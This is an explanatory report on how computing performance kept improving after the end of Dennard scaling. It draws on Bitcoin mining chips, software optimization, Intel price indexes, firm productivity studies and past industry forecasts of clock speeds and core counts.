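| Hardware | Introduced for mining | Speed of one chip (million hashes/s) | Hashes per joule, relative to a GPU |
|---|---|---|---|
| General-purpose processor | January 2009 | 33 | Not given |
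| GPU | September 2010 | 155 (Nvidia) to 675 (AMD) | 1 |
| FPGA | June 2011 | 215 | Up to 5 |
| Custom chip, 130 nm | January 2013 | 330 | 40 |
| Custom chip, 16 nm | Mid-2015 | About 71,000 | About 4,000 |

Taylor gives 8,000 for the last figure in the table, but his other estimates imply 4,000. He estimates that the first custom chips were 40 times as efficient as a GPU, and that the 16-nanometer chips were 100 times as efficient as the first custom chips.

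The FPGA was slower than AMD's best GPU but used less power. The first custom chips were also slower than that GPU, but 40 times as efficient. Computers have typically become 30 percent more efficient each year since 2000, and at that rate the same gain would have taken 14 years.

Efficiency then rose another 100-fold in two and a half years, this time because custom chips caught up on more than a decade of manufacturing progress that other chips had already used. The first custom chips used a 130-nanometer process from about 2001, and later designs reached 16 nanometers by mid-2015.

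Fuchs and Wentzlaff (2019), in *The Accelerator Wall*, separated the effect of better transistors from that of better design. They used the specifications of 2,613 processors and GPUs to estimate how much a chip's performance should improve from its manufacturing process, size and power alone. They counted any further improvement as a return on specialization. Among custom Bitcoin chips, hashes per second per square millimeter rose 510-fold. Better transistors accounted for a factor of 307 and better design for a factor of only 1.7.

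Mining chips got most of their gain from specialization at the start. By one study's figures, even the least capable custom chip produced about 1,000 times as many hashes per square millimeter as an ordinary AMD processor. Later improvements depended on better transistors, as they do for other chips.

Progress since then has been close to the normal rate. The best miners in Taylor's article used about 70 joules per trillion hashes. TheMinerMag's *May June 2025 Report* (2025) listed a new Bitmain machine advertised at 9.5, an improvement of about 28 percent a year. Cambridge Judge Business School's *Cambridge Digital Mining Industry Report* estimated that mining hardware became 24 percent more efficient in the year to June 2024, reaching 28.2 joules per trillion hashes.

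### How much remains once a domain is specialized

Fuchs and Wentzlaff applied the same method to three other domains and projected how much each could still improve if 5 nanometers were the last manufacturing generation.

| Domain | Performance gain so far | Part due to better design | Further performance gain | Further efficiency gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Video decoding, custom chips | × 64 | None in the fastest chips | × 3 to 130 | × 1.2 to 14 |
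| Graphics, GPUs | × 16 | × 1.0 to 1.6 | × 1.4 to 2.5 | × 1.4 to 1.7 |
| Image recognition, FPGAs | × 22.5 | Up to × 6 | × 2.1 to 3.4 | × 2.7 to 3.5 |
| Bitcoin, custom chips | × 600 | About × 2 | × 2 to 20 | × 1.4 to 5 |

Image recognition with neural networks was the youngest of the four domains and the only one in which design had made a large difference. In an article for SIGARCH, a professional group for computer architects, Fuchs and Wentzlaff write that the applications best suited to specialized hardware are stable, well understood and highly parallel, but that for the same reasons designers soon find a nearly optimal design and run out of improvements.

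The ranges in the table are wide because they come from two different assumptions about how performance improves with better transistors. The high end comes from assuming that performance rises in proportion to a chip's physical capability, and the low end from assuming that it rises only with the logarithm of that capability. For video decoding, the two results differ by a factor of more than 40, so the method does not estimate the limit precisely.

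Bitcoin miners have already reached one of the projected limits. Fuchs and Wentzlaff expected efficiency to stop improving at 24 to 82 billion hashes per joule. Bitmain's 9.5 joules per trillion hashes equals 105 billion hashes per joule, 28 percent above the upper limit. TheEnergyMag's *From Exahash to Gigawatt* (2026) reports that new machines from five manufacturers use in the "low-teens" of joules per trillion hashes. At 13 joules, a machine produces 77 billion hashes per joule, just inside the range. Chipmakers have continued past 5 nanometers, so this doesn't contradict the finding that mining chips depend mainly on better transistors.

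### Are the easy gains gone?

John Hennessy took a similar view in a January 2026 lecture at Stanford. He argued that the first decade of domain-specific architectures, another name for accelerators, was nearly over and that the easy gains were "largely harvested." He thought further progress would require improving algorithms, AI models, chip designs and manufacturing together.

The energy figures support him, because designers can eliminate the energy used to control instructions only once. Yu and Wentzlaff's newer work on chip area, *Area Bloating and the Future of Specialization* (2026), also supports him. They modeled accelerators over the next eight manufacturing generations. As transistors shrink more slowly, adding more of them means making chips larger. Matching past performance gains would require at least 78 times the chip area and 117 times the manufacturing cost. Stacking layers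 of circuits would take up less area but concentrate more heat there, although Yu and Wentzlaff found that liquid cooling could handle a limited number of layers.

*Defying Moore*, an article in *Communications of the ACM*, gives the best evidence against Hennessy's view. It describes Galileo, a simulated 12-nanometer chip that outperforms Nvidia's 7-nanometer A100 and 5-nanometer H100. The design leaves out GPU features that neural networks don't need, such as 64-bit arithmetic, and before the program requests data, it moves that data to where the chip will use it. If a better design can outweigh two generations of manufacturing progress, recent leading chips still had a lot of room for improvement.

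The article also estimates how much a neural network gains from better transistors alone. In its example for language models, calculation takes 64 percent of the running time, moving data takes 26 percent, and delays that depend partly on chip area take the other 10 percent. Moving from 12 to 3 nanometers speeds up calculation 14.5-fold and shortens the delays by a factor of about 2.6, but does nothing for memory bandwidth:

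speedup = 1 / (0.64/14.5 + 0.26/1 + 0.10/2.6) = 2.9

This has the same form as Amdahl's law, with data movement as the serial part. Three manufacturing generations would normally have brought an eightfold gain. Language models use memory heavily and Bitcoin chips hardly use it, which may explain why the result seems to conflict with Fuchs and Wentzlaff's finding that better transistors brought most of the progress.

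Hennessy's claim is convincing for simpler control and lower precision, where few further steps remain. It is less convincing for data movement, which limited the first TPU in 2015 and still limits many AI chips. Galileo suggests that substantial gains are possible there, but its evidence comes from a simulated chip, which is weaker than evidence from a manufactured one.

### Rewriting one program

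Software can also produce large, one-time gains. In *There's Plenty of Room at the Top* (2020), Leiserson, Thompson and colleagues argued that software, algorithms and chip design would replace smaller transistors as the main sources of performance. They expected the gains to be "opportunistic, uneven, and sporadic," with diminishing returns.

In their best-known example, they multiply two large matrices (tables of numbers) on one machine and improve only the program. Teaching slides from FastCode (2024) give a detailed version in which each matrix has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, so each multiplication takes about 137 billion arithmetic operations.

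| Version | Running time (seconds) | Gain from this step | Total speedup |
|---|---|---|---|
| Python | 21,042 | – | 1 |
| Java | 2,387 | × 8.8 | 9 |
| C | 1,156 | × 2.1 | 18 |
| Loops in a better order | 178 | × 6.5 | 118 |
| Compiler optimization switched on | 54.6 | × 3.3 | 385 |
| Work divided among 18 cores | 3.04 | × 18 | 6,921 |
| Matrices split into small blocks | 1.30 | × 2.3 | 16,197 |
| Vector instructions chosen by the compiler | 0.70 | × 1.9 | 30,272 |
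| Vector instructions chosen by hand | 0.39 | × 1.8 | 53,292 |

Python is slow here because it handles each small operation separately while the program runs, whereas Java and C compilers translate the program into the processor's own instructions. Changing the order of the loops makes the program read neighboring numbers in memory, so more of them are already in the cache when the core needs them. Splitting the matrices into blocks helps for the same reason. Vector instructions handle several numbers at once.

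The first four changes made the program 385 times as fast on a single core. Programmers could have made such improvements earlier, but had less reason to do so while clock speeds were still rising. The other changes used the parallel hardware that replaced faster clocks. They brought another 140-fold gain, equivalent to 26 years of progress at 21 percent a year.

Most users could gain far less than the total speedup of 53,000. PyPy's *Repeating a Matrix Multiplication Benchmark* (2018) calls Python "completely unsuited" to the task. Programmers who need to multiply large matrices normally call a library that experts have already tuned. Intel's library took 0.41 seconds on the same machine, about as long as the best version in the exercise, so someone who already used it would have gained almost nothing.

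The exercise shows that an untuned program can waste much of a machine's speed, but also that tuning soon reaches a limit. The final version reached about 42 percent of the machine's theoretical peak, so even a perfect program could run only about 2.4 times as fast. Programs with less regular work would also gain less from the extra cores and vector instructions.

### Chess ratings

Chess shows how hardware and software gains can together improve an outcome that people care about. Ed Felten, a computer scientist writing for Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy, plotted the Elo ratings of chess programs from the 1980s to the late 2010s. A player rated 100 Elo points above an opponent should win 64 percent of the time. The programs' ratings rose in an almost straight line for more than 30 years, even though both computing power and the efficiency of chess algorithms grew exponentially.

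If each doubling of speed adds about the same number of points, steady doubling should produce a straight line, and the end of Dennard scaling should have bent it. The doubling time of single-thread performance lengthened from 1.7 to 3.6 years, so faster cores would have added less than half as many points a year as before. Felten saw no obvious bend, which suggests that better algorithms or additional cores made up much of the difference. His chart does not show how much each contributed.

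Jumps in hardware also look smaller when measured in rating points. If faster hardware and better algorithms each provide half of the usual yearly rise in rating, a new chip worth ten years of hardware progress would add as many points as five years of normal progress in chess. Several smaller jumps like this could look like a straight line on a chart covering three decades.

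## Economic evidence from chip prices and firms

Prices and company accounts show more than benchmarks do about what buyers gained from chips. Intel's price lists cover the years of the transition away from Dennard scaling, unlike the GPU price records that begin in 2006. Economists have drawn opposite conclusions from Intel's lists.

### Adjusting a price for quality

A quality-adjusted price index tracks the price of a fixed amount of performance over time. Suppose a chip that scores 100 on a benchmark costs $300. A year later, $300 buys a chip that scores 150, and a chip that scores 100 costs $200. The quality-adjusted price has fallen by a third, even though the typical new chip still costs $300.

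One of the two main ways statisticians estimate quality-adjusted changes in chip prices is a matched-model index, which compares the price of the same chip at two dates and averages the changes across chips. It works well if manufacturers cut the prices of old chips when better ones arrive. If an old chip stays at $300 until it leaves the market, the index shows no price change and misses the improvement in the newer chips.

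A hedonic index uses regression to compare different chips. Byrne, Oliner and Sichel (2017), in *How Fast Are Semiconductor Prices Falling?*, fitted this equation to each pair of neighboring years:

ln(price) = a + b × ln(performance) + d × (1 in the second year, 0 in the first)

The coefficient b measures how much more a faster chip costs at a given time. The change in price for a chip of fixed performance is e^d − 1. Between 2010 and 2011, d was −1.027, so such a chip became about 64 percent cheaper. Between 2012 and 2013, d was −0.251, and the price fell only 22 percent.

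### Two readings of Intel's price lists

The official US Producer Price Index for microprocessors fell by 48 percent a year from 2000 to 2004, but by only 6 percent a year from 2009 to 2013. Byrne and colleagues argued that much of this slowdown came from a change in Intel's list prices. Within a year of release, Intel cut the price of every desktop chip it introduced in 2000 and 2001, compared with about 60 percent of those introduced from 2004 to 2009 and about 20 percent of those from 2010 to 2012.

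Two explanations have been proposed for why Intel's list prices stayed flat as chips aged. Intel may have given some customers larger discounts over time. Or it may have kept the prices it actually charged fixed, in which case most buyers would have moved on to newer chips. In both cases, the list prices of older chips would be a poor guide to what people were paying.

Byrne and colleagues therefore preferred to use prices from a chip's first year on sale and to measure its performance by SPEC scores. They had scores for 177 desktop chips, about half of those on the lists. They also tried including older chips' prices and replacing SPEC scores with technical characteristics such as clock speed, number of cores and cache size.

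| Annual fall in price | 2000–2004 | 2004–2009 | 2009–2013 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SPEC scores, first-year prices (preferred) | 42% | 46% | 42% |
| SPEC scores, all prices | 40% | 42% | 27% |
| Characteristics, first-year prices | 41% | 18% | 14% |
| Characteristics, all prices | 41% | 25% | 12% |
| Official index | 48% | 26% | 6% |

By their preferred measure, buyers saw no slowdown at all. By the official index, progress in prices had nearly ended.

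Flamm (2021), in *Measuring Moore's Law*, found a real slowdown. He compared every pair of consecutive Intel price lists from 1996 to 2014, included chips of all ages, and described each chip by characteristics such as its power consumption and architecture (the design family it belonged to). He also collected prices from internet retailers for 2001 to 2010.

| Annual fall in price | Flamm, list prices | Flamm, retail prices | Official index |
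|---|---|---|---|
| December 2001 to April 2004 | 50% | 40% | 47% |
| April 2004 to January 2006 | 10% | 5% | 25% |
| January 2006 to January 2009 | 35% | 20% | 29% |
| January 2009 to November 2010 | 13% | 16% | 11% |
| November 2010 to July 2014 | 3.5% | No data | 4% |

The chip prices in Flamm's data nearly stopped falling in 2004 and 2005, then fell quickly again after Intel replaced the Pentium 4 with the Core 2 Duo. Single-core SPEC scores followed a similar pattern, rising slowly for two years and then sharply in 2006. This evidence suggests that improvements for buyers paused, partly recovered, and then slowed for a longer period.

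### Why the estimates differ

Estimates of how fast quality-adjusted chip prices fell depend more on the performance measure than on which prices are included. For 2009 to 2013, including older chips' prices lowers Byrne and colleagues' estimate from 42 to 27 percent a year, while replacing SPEC scores with chip characteristics lowers it to 14 percent.

Byrne and colleagues rejected the lower figure because their regression on chip characteristics implied that quality improved very slowly after 2004 and not at all after 2010, much like clock speed, while SPEC scores kept rising. They argued that accepting the figure would mean believing either that SPEC was badly wrong or that buyers placed almost no value on performance.

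Flamm replied that a chip's characteristics also affect its production cost, so a regression that leaves them out can give the wrong answer even if the benchmark measures performance perfectly. He showed this with a simulated market in which the price of every type of chip fell by $10. A regression that used only speed estimated a fall of $75.

Sawyer and So, two economists at the US Bureau of Labor Statistics, which produces the official index, tested this on real prices. They wrote in *A new approach for quality adjusting PPI microprocessors* (2018) that the dispute had guided their work on the index. In an earlier version of the paper, according to Flamm, they reproduced the fast decline after 2009 using only SPEC scores and first-year prices. When they added chip characteristics, the decline became much slower, and statistical tests strongly favored keeping them.

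Using only first-year prices also has a weakness, because it gives a lot of weight to chips that few people were buying yet. Intel's expert witness told European regulators that production of a new processor starts at low volumes and takes three to five quarters to build up.

Flamm used the retail data to look for hidden discounts. For 163 chips sold between 2000 and 2010, he found no change after 2006 in how retail prices followed list prices. But Byrne and colleagues had pointed out, in response to his earlier work, that large computer makers may have paid less than list price while small buyers paid in full. Intel gave large customers substantial discounts before 2006, even on its newest chips. The retail data also end in 2010, just before the estimates diverge most.

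#### A simpler check

Flamm's method can miss progress in the same way as a matched-model index. His regression has a separate term for each architecture. If a new architecture offers more performance at the same price, that term can absorb the improvement, and the index then doesn't count it as a price drop. After 2010 his hedonic index fell by 3.5 percent a year and his matched-model index by 2.3 percent, both close to the official figure. Adams and Sawyer (2024) found in *Hedonic Price Indexes under Static Pricing* that microprocessor prices change mostly when new products replace old ones, which is when this problem is greatest.

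Byrne and colleagues' index has the opposite problem as a measure of performance per dollar. In most years after 2007, their coefficient b was about 2.6, so a chip that was 10 percent faster than another cost about 28 percent more. Their index therefore falls by about 22 percent when performance improves by 10 percent at the same price. That may be right for someone who needs a single fast chip, but a buyer who can spread work over several cheaper chips gets only 10 percent more performance per dollar.

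Their data can also be used to estimate growth in performance per dollar without a regression. The average list price of new desktop chips fell by 11 percent a year from 2000 to 2013, with no sign of a slowdown late in the period. Average SPEC scores, counting all of a chip's cores, rose by about 41 percent a year until 2004 and by 29 percent afterward. If prices fell at the same rate in both periods, performance per dollar grew by 58 percent a year before 2004 and 45 percent after. For chips running one integer program at a time, Flamm's benchmark figures imply a larger slowdown, from 49 to 31 percent.

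Performance that cost $100 in 2004 would have cost about 50 cents in 2013 by Byrne and colleagues' preferred index, $3.50 by the simple calculation, and $17 by the official index. The $3.50 figure is the most plausible for buyers whose software could use several cores. It implies a modest change in the rate at which prices fell.

However, most people buy computers rather than bare chips, and computer prices also began to fall more slowly. Flamm reports that the official price index for desktops and laptops fell by up to 40 percent a year in the late 1990s, but mostly by 10 to 20 percent a year in the mid-2010s. Newswise's *New Study Suggests That Rapid Innovation in Semiconductors Provides Hope* quotes Byrne and colleagues calling this a new puzzle, since cheaper processors should have made computers cheaper. They suspected that the official computer index was faulty as well.

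The Bureau of Labor Statistics has since adopted a hedonic method that combines the two approaches. Its model for desktop processors uses a performance benchmark and any characteristics that a selection procedure picks out. Statisticians re-estimate the model every quarter.

### Memory prices and manufacturing costs

Memory chips help separate the effects of the end of Dennard scaling from those of a later slowdown in Moore's law. Memory buyers mainly want more storage for their money, which depends much more on fitting more cells onto a chip than on clock speed. In Flamm's data, the Bank of Japan's index of memory prices fell by 24 percent a year from 2001 to 2005, 29 percent from 2005 to 2011, and 14 percent from 2011 to 2016. Memory prices therefore kept falling quickly through the switch to multicore processors, and their decline slowed about seven years later. The especially slow decline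 in processor prices after 2010 may likewise have more to do with manufacturing, or with Intel's pricing, than with the end of faster clocks.

Intel's own cost figures are less useful because the company revised them. In 2012 it told investors that its cost per transistor had fallen by about 30 percent a year until 2007 and by 18 percent a year afterward. In 2015 it put the earlier declines at only 12 to 18 percent a year and the latest slightly higher, at 19 percent. Flamm thinks Intel had switched from counting the transistors on its actual chips to using a theoretical measure of density. In both versions, cost per transistor kept falling after 2004.

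### Swedish firms before and after multicore

Even if chips kept getting cheaper, firms whose software could use only one core gained less from them. Neil Thompson, an economist at MIT, used this difference between firms as a natural experiment. His preliminary draft, *Moore's Law goes Multicore*, gives the fullest account.

The study compared firms that happened to use parallel software with firms that did not. Both groups should have benefited while clock speeds were rising, but the firms with parallel software should have pulled ahead once chipmakers began adding cores instead.

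A market research company surveyed about 6,600 Swedish workplaces between 2001 and 2007 about the software they used. Thompson linked the answers to the firms' accounts. He chose Sweden because its company accounts were unusually complete, though only about 35 percent of the sample had enough data for the full analysis.

To find out which software could use several cores, he sent a questionnaire to about 300 computer scientists at three American universities and in industry. About a fifth replied, rating how parallel each type of software was in practice on a seven-point scale. Accounting and antivirus programs scored relatively high, and web browsers and compilers scored low. Each workplace's score was the simple average of the scores for the types of software it used.

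The outcome was total factor productivity, a firm's output relative to all its inputs:

productivity = sales / (labor^α × capital^β × materials^γ)

The exponents are each input's share of costs. Thompson calculated how much each firm's productivity growth changed between the years before 2004 and 2005 to 2007. He then tested whether the change was larger where software had been more parallel in 2003. Comparing each firm with its own past cancels out lasting differences between firms.

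In firms whose software was one standard deviation more parallel, annual productivity growth rose by 0.75 percentage points more. From 2001 to 2007, productivity grew by a total of 2.5 percentage points more in the third of firms with the most parallel software than in the third with the least, and all of that gap appeared after multicore chips went on sale in 2005.

Several checks supported the result:

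- When Thompson pretended that the change had happened in 2002, he found no effect.
- When he used only the ranking of software types, and not their exact scores, the effect was 0.62 points.
- When he shuffled the labels "more parallel" and "less parallel" among firms 10,000 times, only 2.9 percent of the shuffles produced a gap as large as the real one.
- When he allowed every industry to have its own productivity path from year to year, the effect remained, although it grew less between 2005 and 2007.

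He also argued that firms could not have prepared for the change. They had chosen their software for other reasons, and rewriting it took years. The statistics package Stata had no multicore version until 2006, and its typical command ran only 2.7 times as fast on eight cores. The film studio DreamWorks began rewriting its animation software in 2008.

#### Reasons for doubt

The parallelism scores are the weakest part of the study. About 60 people answered the questionnaire, and some questions got only a few replies. In a pilot version, respondents could not say how parallel software had been in 2004, so Thompson asked about current software. Some programs may have become parallel only after multicore chips arrived. The scores also do not account for how heavily a firm used each program or which company's version it had.

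The firms with more parallel software also had lower sales, fewer employees and fewer IT staff than the others. Productivity had been growing at a similar rate in both groups before 2004, but the data cover only a few earlier years, so there was little time for a difference to show up.

The effect also seems large and fast. Computers typically lasted about four years, so most machines in use in 2005 would still have had a single core. Thompson cites an estimate that firms spent about 4 percent of their revenue on IT in 2002. It would be surprising if one property of their software, running on the minority of machines with multiple cores, raised productivity by one or two percent so soon. An unmeasured difference between the firms may explain part of the gap.

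A later summary on MIT's website, *The Economic Impact of Moore's Law* (2023), keeps the main conclusion that firms with unsuitable software benefited much less from later chips. The study is reasonable evidence that the change affected firms unequally. It can't show whether firms as a whole did better or worse, because it measures only the gap between them.

Byrne, Oliner and Sichel (2013), in *Is the Information Technology Revolution Over?*, found that IT still added significantly to US labor productivity growth after 2004, but less than it had from 1995 to 2004. National statistics can't isolate the cause of this slowdown because many other things changed in those years, including how much firms had left to computerize.

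### Fast lanes and slow lanes

Thompson and Svenja Spanuth argued in *The Decline of Computers as a General Purpose Technology* (2021) that such inequality would grow. For decades, better processors attracted more buyers, whose spending paid for the next generation of processors. This cycle benefited all computer users, including those whose needs were too small to justify a specialized chip.

The cycle can also run backward. When processors improve more slowly, people replace their computers less often, so chipmakers have less money for new designs and factories. Users with large, highly parallel workloads move to accelerators, which takes still more money out of the market for general processors. Those users get faster improvement, but everyone else is left with processors that improve less than they would have if the market had stayed together.

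Whether a specialized chip is worth designing depends on how long general processors take to catch up with it. If the chip starts with a tenfold advantage, they take 5.5 years when improving by 52 percent a year and 12 years when improving by 21 percent. If the design costs $30 million and each chip saves its owner $1,000 for every year it stays ahead, the designer must sell about 5,500 chips to break even in the first case, but only 2,500 in the second. Slower progress in general processors thus makes specialized chips viable in smaller markets.

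Rising design costs work against specialized chips. Flamm cites an estimate that designing an advanced chip cost less than $30 million in 2004 and about $270 million in 2014. At the higher cost and slower rate of improvement, the same designer would have to sell over 22,000 chips. Designers can save money by using older manufacturing processes, but they lose some of the speed advantage. This favors a split between the largest markets, which can pay for advanced specialized chips, and many smaller ones, which can't.

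Other figures from Flamm fit a weakening cycle. Intel's chief executive said in 2016 that people were replacing PCs every five or six years, rather than every four as before. In 2018 the chipmaker GlobalFoundries stopped developing its next manufacturing process because most of its customers had no plans to use it. That left three companies developing the most advanced processes for processors. None of this proves that accelerators caused the slowdown in general processors, since physical limits would have slowed them anyway.

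### More research for the same progress

A steady trend can also hide a growing effort to maintain it. Byrne and colleagues calculate that Intel took an average of 1.9 years to move from one manufacturing generation to the next, both between 1994 and 2004 and between 2004 and 2014. A chart of these dates would show no change at the end of Dennard scaling.

Soft Machines' *Economics after Moore's Law* reports an estimate by the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues that the research effort needed to keep up this pace rose roughly eightfold between 1995 and 2015. That is about 11 percent a year. Bloom and colleagues measured effort by dividing spending on research and development by researchers' salaries, which gives roughly the number of researchers the money could have paid for.

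If the pace of progress stayed the same, each unit of research in 2015 contributed about an eighth as much to it as in 1995. The estimate covers years before and after 2004, so it does not show that the end of Dennard scaling made research less productive. But it does mean that Moore's law continued partly because the industry could afford to keep spending more. The cost of an advanced factory has also risen, to more than $10 billion. Intel's next manufacturing generation after 2014 took about five years instead of two.

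## What engineers predicted before and during the change

Intel's engineers warned about power years before the company changed its plans, and multicore chips were already on sale by the time it did. Even so, the industry's forecasts of clock speed stayed far too high until 2007.

### Early warnings about power

In 1999 Shekhar Borkar of Intel warned in *IEEE Micro* that continued scaling would push power density past manageable limits, as KubeDojo's *The Multicore Wall* recounts. Gelsinger, also at Intel, made a similar case at a large chip-design conference in February 2001. He assumed that transistor counts and clock speeds would keep doubling every two years while voltage barely fell, which meant that by 2008 processors would need far too much power to be practical. The Register (2001) reported his remark that no one wants to carry "a nuclear reactor in their laptop" onto a plane.

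Gelsinger proposed putting several processors on one chip, adding special-purpose circuits, enlarging the cache, and letting one core run more than one instruction sequence at a time. Designers later did all of these. But he ended his paper by predicting that a processor in 2010 would have a billion transistors, run at 20 to 30 GHz, and perform a trillion operations a second.

The forecast for transistor counts was accurate, since Intel was selling a processor with 1.17 billion transistors by about 2010. The forecast for clock speed was five to eight times too high. Intel did reach a trillion operations a second on an experimental chip called Polaris, but with 80 simple cores instead of a very fast clock.

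In 1989, Intel had made the opposite mistake of predicting too low a clock speed. It expected a processor in 2000 to have 50 million transistors and run at just over 250 MHz. The Pentium 4 of 2000 had 42 million transistors and ran at 1.5 GHz, about six times the predicted speed. Like Gelsinger's forecast, the 1989 forecast was close on transistors and badly wrong on clock speed. Gelsinger mentioned the earlier underestimate in his paper, and it may have encouraged him to predict a high clock speed.

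### The industry's clock-speed forecasts

The International Technology Roadmap for Semiconductors (ITRS) was a shared forecast that chipmakers and their suppliers used to coordinate research. More than 800 people contributed to the 2001 edition. *ITRS-2001 Overview* (Kahng, 2002) reproduced that edition's clock-speed projections. The table compares them with the clock speeds of Intel's desktop chips.

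| Year | Roadmap (GHz) | Actual (GHz) | Roadmap ÷ actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2001 | 1.7 | 2.0 | 0.8 |
| 2005 | 5.2 | 3.8 | 1.4 |
| 2007 | 6.7 | 3.8 | 1.8 |
| 2010 | 11.5 | 3.8 | 3.0 |
| 2013 | 19.3 | About 4 | 4.8 |
| 2016 | 28.8 | About 4 | 7.2 |

The actual figure for 2005 to 2010 is the clock speed of the fastest Pentium 4. Most of the chips that replaced it had lower clock speeds, so the table understates the error in those years.

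*The End of an Era in Processor Evolution* found that Intel's clock speeds rose about 100-fold per decade from the mid-1990s, or 58 percent a year. The roadmap projected slower growth of 26 percent a year until 2007 and 17 to 18 percent afterward, when clock speeds would rise only about as fast as the transistors themselves improved. Its contributors also expected processors to have several cores, and they recognized that designers could not make pipeline stages much shorter.

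Their largest mistake was about voltage. They assumed that the supply voltage of fast processors would fall from 1.2 volts in 2001 to 0.4 volts in 2016, and the threshold voltage from 190 millivolts to 3 millivolts. They accepted that leakage would rise about a thousandfold as a result. Supply voltage instead stayed near 1 volt. Switching energy depends on the square of the voltage, so each switch takes about six times as much energy at 1 volt as at 0.4 volts. With the same power budget, the projected 28.8 GHz becomes about 4.6 GHz, which is close to what chips reached. By this rough calculation, the voltage assumption alone could account for most of the error.

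Kahng notes that the roadmap's figures were partly predictions and partly requirements for suppliers. The contributors knew that power management would have to improve 25-fold by 2016 to meet those figures. But even a more cautious scenario in an earlier update, "without innovation," had clock speeds doubling every six years after 2005. Starting from 3.4 GHz, that gives about 12 GHz in 2016, three times the actual speed.

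The roadmap's forecasts remained too high well after the first signs of trouble. According to Berkeley Lab's *The MANYCORE Revolution* (2009), the 2005 edition predicted clock speeds of more than 12 GHz by 2009. That was about a quarter higher than the 9.6 GHz or so implied by the 2001 edition, even though Intel had already canceled Tejas. The 2007 edition cut the projections to roughly the clock speeds of the chips Intel was selling.

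Ray Kurzweil brought the older numbers to a wider audience in *The Singularity Is Near* (2005). According to *Microprocessor Clock Speed*, a source note for one of the book's charts, the data for 2001 to 2016 came from the roadmap's 2002 update. Most of those years were still in the future, so much of the chart's exponential trend was a forecast.

Forecasts of transistor counts erred in the other direction. ITRS's *Overall Roadmap Technology Characteristics* (2003) assumed that the number of transistors on a processor would double only every three years, but Intel introduced a new manufacturing generation about every two years until 2014. The roadmap forecast 773 million transistors on a desktop-class chip in volume production in 2010 and 1.5 billion on a newly introduced one. The Intel processor with 1.17 billion transistors falls between the two.

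Intel's own targets were also too high. The company had designed the Pentium 4's architecture to allow clock speeds beyond 10 GHz. In *The Free Lunch Is Over* (2004), the programmer Herb Sutter calculated that the trend before 2003 would have produced a 10 GHz chip by early 2005, but reported that Intel was selling 3.4 GHz chips. Intel had postponed a 4 GHz model in mid-2004 and dropped it that fall.

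Sutter also observed that growth had stalled two years earlier and that most people had only recently noticed. Specialists had identified the cause about five years before the stall, but the industry's main forecast got its timing and severity wrong. To predict clock speeds, engineers had to foresee the power problem and also guess how long new designs and materials could postpone it.

### The successors already existed

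By 2004, engineers had been building parallel computers for decades. Gustafson had used a machine with 1,024 processors in 1988, and businesses had long used servers with several processor chips. Programmers had been writing software to handle simultaneous tasks since the 1960s.

Engineers also knew the idea of putting several cores on one chip from the 1996 Stanford proposal by Kunle Olukotun and colleagues, and from IBM's POWER4. In 2005, when dual-core chips reached desktop computers, Intel expected 85 percent of its processors to be multicore by 2006, according to AnandTech.

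GPUs were a less obvious successor, because video games paid for their development. Before Nvidia's G80 chip and CUDA, a programmer who wanted to use a GPU for another purpose had to write the calculation as if it were drawing an image. The G80 had 128 small cores, and CUDA let programmers control them in a version of C. Berkeley Lab's researchers thought that game developers had encouraged this change, because they wanted GPUs to simulate physical objects and control characters as well as draw them.

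The time from an idea to its widespread use depends on what counts as a beginning and as widespread use. These are some reasonable choices:

| Development | Early example | Wide use | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Several cores on one chip, from the proposal | Stanford paper, 1996 | Most new Intel processors, about 2006 | 10 years |
| Several cores on one chip, from the first major product | IBM POWER4, 2001 | Most new Intel processors, about 2006 | 5 years |
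| General computing on GPUs, in AI research | CUDA, 2007 | Neural-network training, early 2010s | About 5 years |
| Accelerators in supercomputers | CUDA, 2007 | 277 of the TOP500 machines, 2026 | 19 years |
| Special-purpose chips in data centers | Gelsinger's proposal for special-purpose circuits, 2001 | Google's first TPU, 2015 | 14 years |

The lag was long partly because alternatives to ordinary processors kept failing commercially. *The Parallel Revolution Has Started* (Patterson, 2008) lists companies that had built parallel computers, including Thinking Machines, MasPar and Kendall Square Research, and gives their failure rate as 100 percent. According to the National Research Council, one reason was that general-purpose chips sold in such large numbers and improved so quickly that they soon overtook designs that were technically better for a particular task.

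Patterson expected parallel computing to succeed this time because no one was building a faster single core for it to compete with. The commercial record before 2004 was therefore a poor guide. It showed how parallel machines fared against single cores that were improving rapidly, and that improvement was about to slow. Someone looking for a successor to the single core in 2003 could have found multicore chips and GPUs, but also many other candidates with similar records of failure.

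### What programmers expected

Sutter's main prediction was that existing programs would stop getting much faster on new processors unless programmers rewrote them to do several things at once. He expected this to change how people wrote software as much as object-oriented programming had in the 1990s. He also warned that the work would be difficult, because errors in concurrent programs may appear only when several processors run them at the same time.

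He was right that rewriting software for multiple cores would be slow and that its benefits would be uneven, as the modest gains from Stata's multicore version showed. But he was too pessimistic about single cores. He expected larger caches to provide most of their future gains and thought designers had already found the easy ways to do more work per cycle. Programmers were used to much faster growth, but in Preshing's data single cores still became more than four times as fast from 2004 to 2012, mainly by doing more work per cycle.

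### The forecasts of very many cores

Researchers at Berkeley, including David Patterson, spent nearly two years discussing what should replace faster clocks. Their December 2006 report, *The Landscape of Parallel Computing Research*, described the industry's plan as doubling the number of cores with each manufacturing generation. They expected diminishing returns from this approach at 16 and 32 cores, and recommended aiming for thousands of much simpler cores per chip. According to HPCwire's *Our Manycore Future* (2007), they thought success could set the direction of hardware and software for the next 30 years.

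In 2008, Patterson told programmers to expect twice as many cores every two years, "ready or not." The table shows the core counts that rate would give, starting from two cores in 2006.

| Year | Doubling every two years | MacBook Pro | Large server chip |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2006 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 2017 | 91 | 4 | 28 |
| 2026 | 2,048 | 18 | About 192 |

The 2026 laptop figure is for Apple's M5 Pro, and the server figure assumes two threads per core on a chip that runs 384 threads. Over 20 years, core counts doubled about every six years in these laptops and every three years in large server chips. Servers can use more cores because they handle many separate requests, while most people's laptop programs can't keep dozens of cores busy.

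Patterson also suggested planning on "little improvement" in clock speed, perhaps 8 percent a year. Even that was too high. At that rate, clock speeds would have quadrupled by 2026, from about 3.2 GHz to nearly 13 GHz, but Apple's M5 runs at 4.6 GHz and the fastest desktop chips exceed 6 GHz only briefly.

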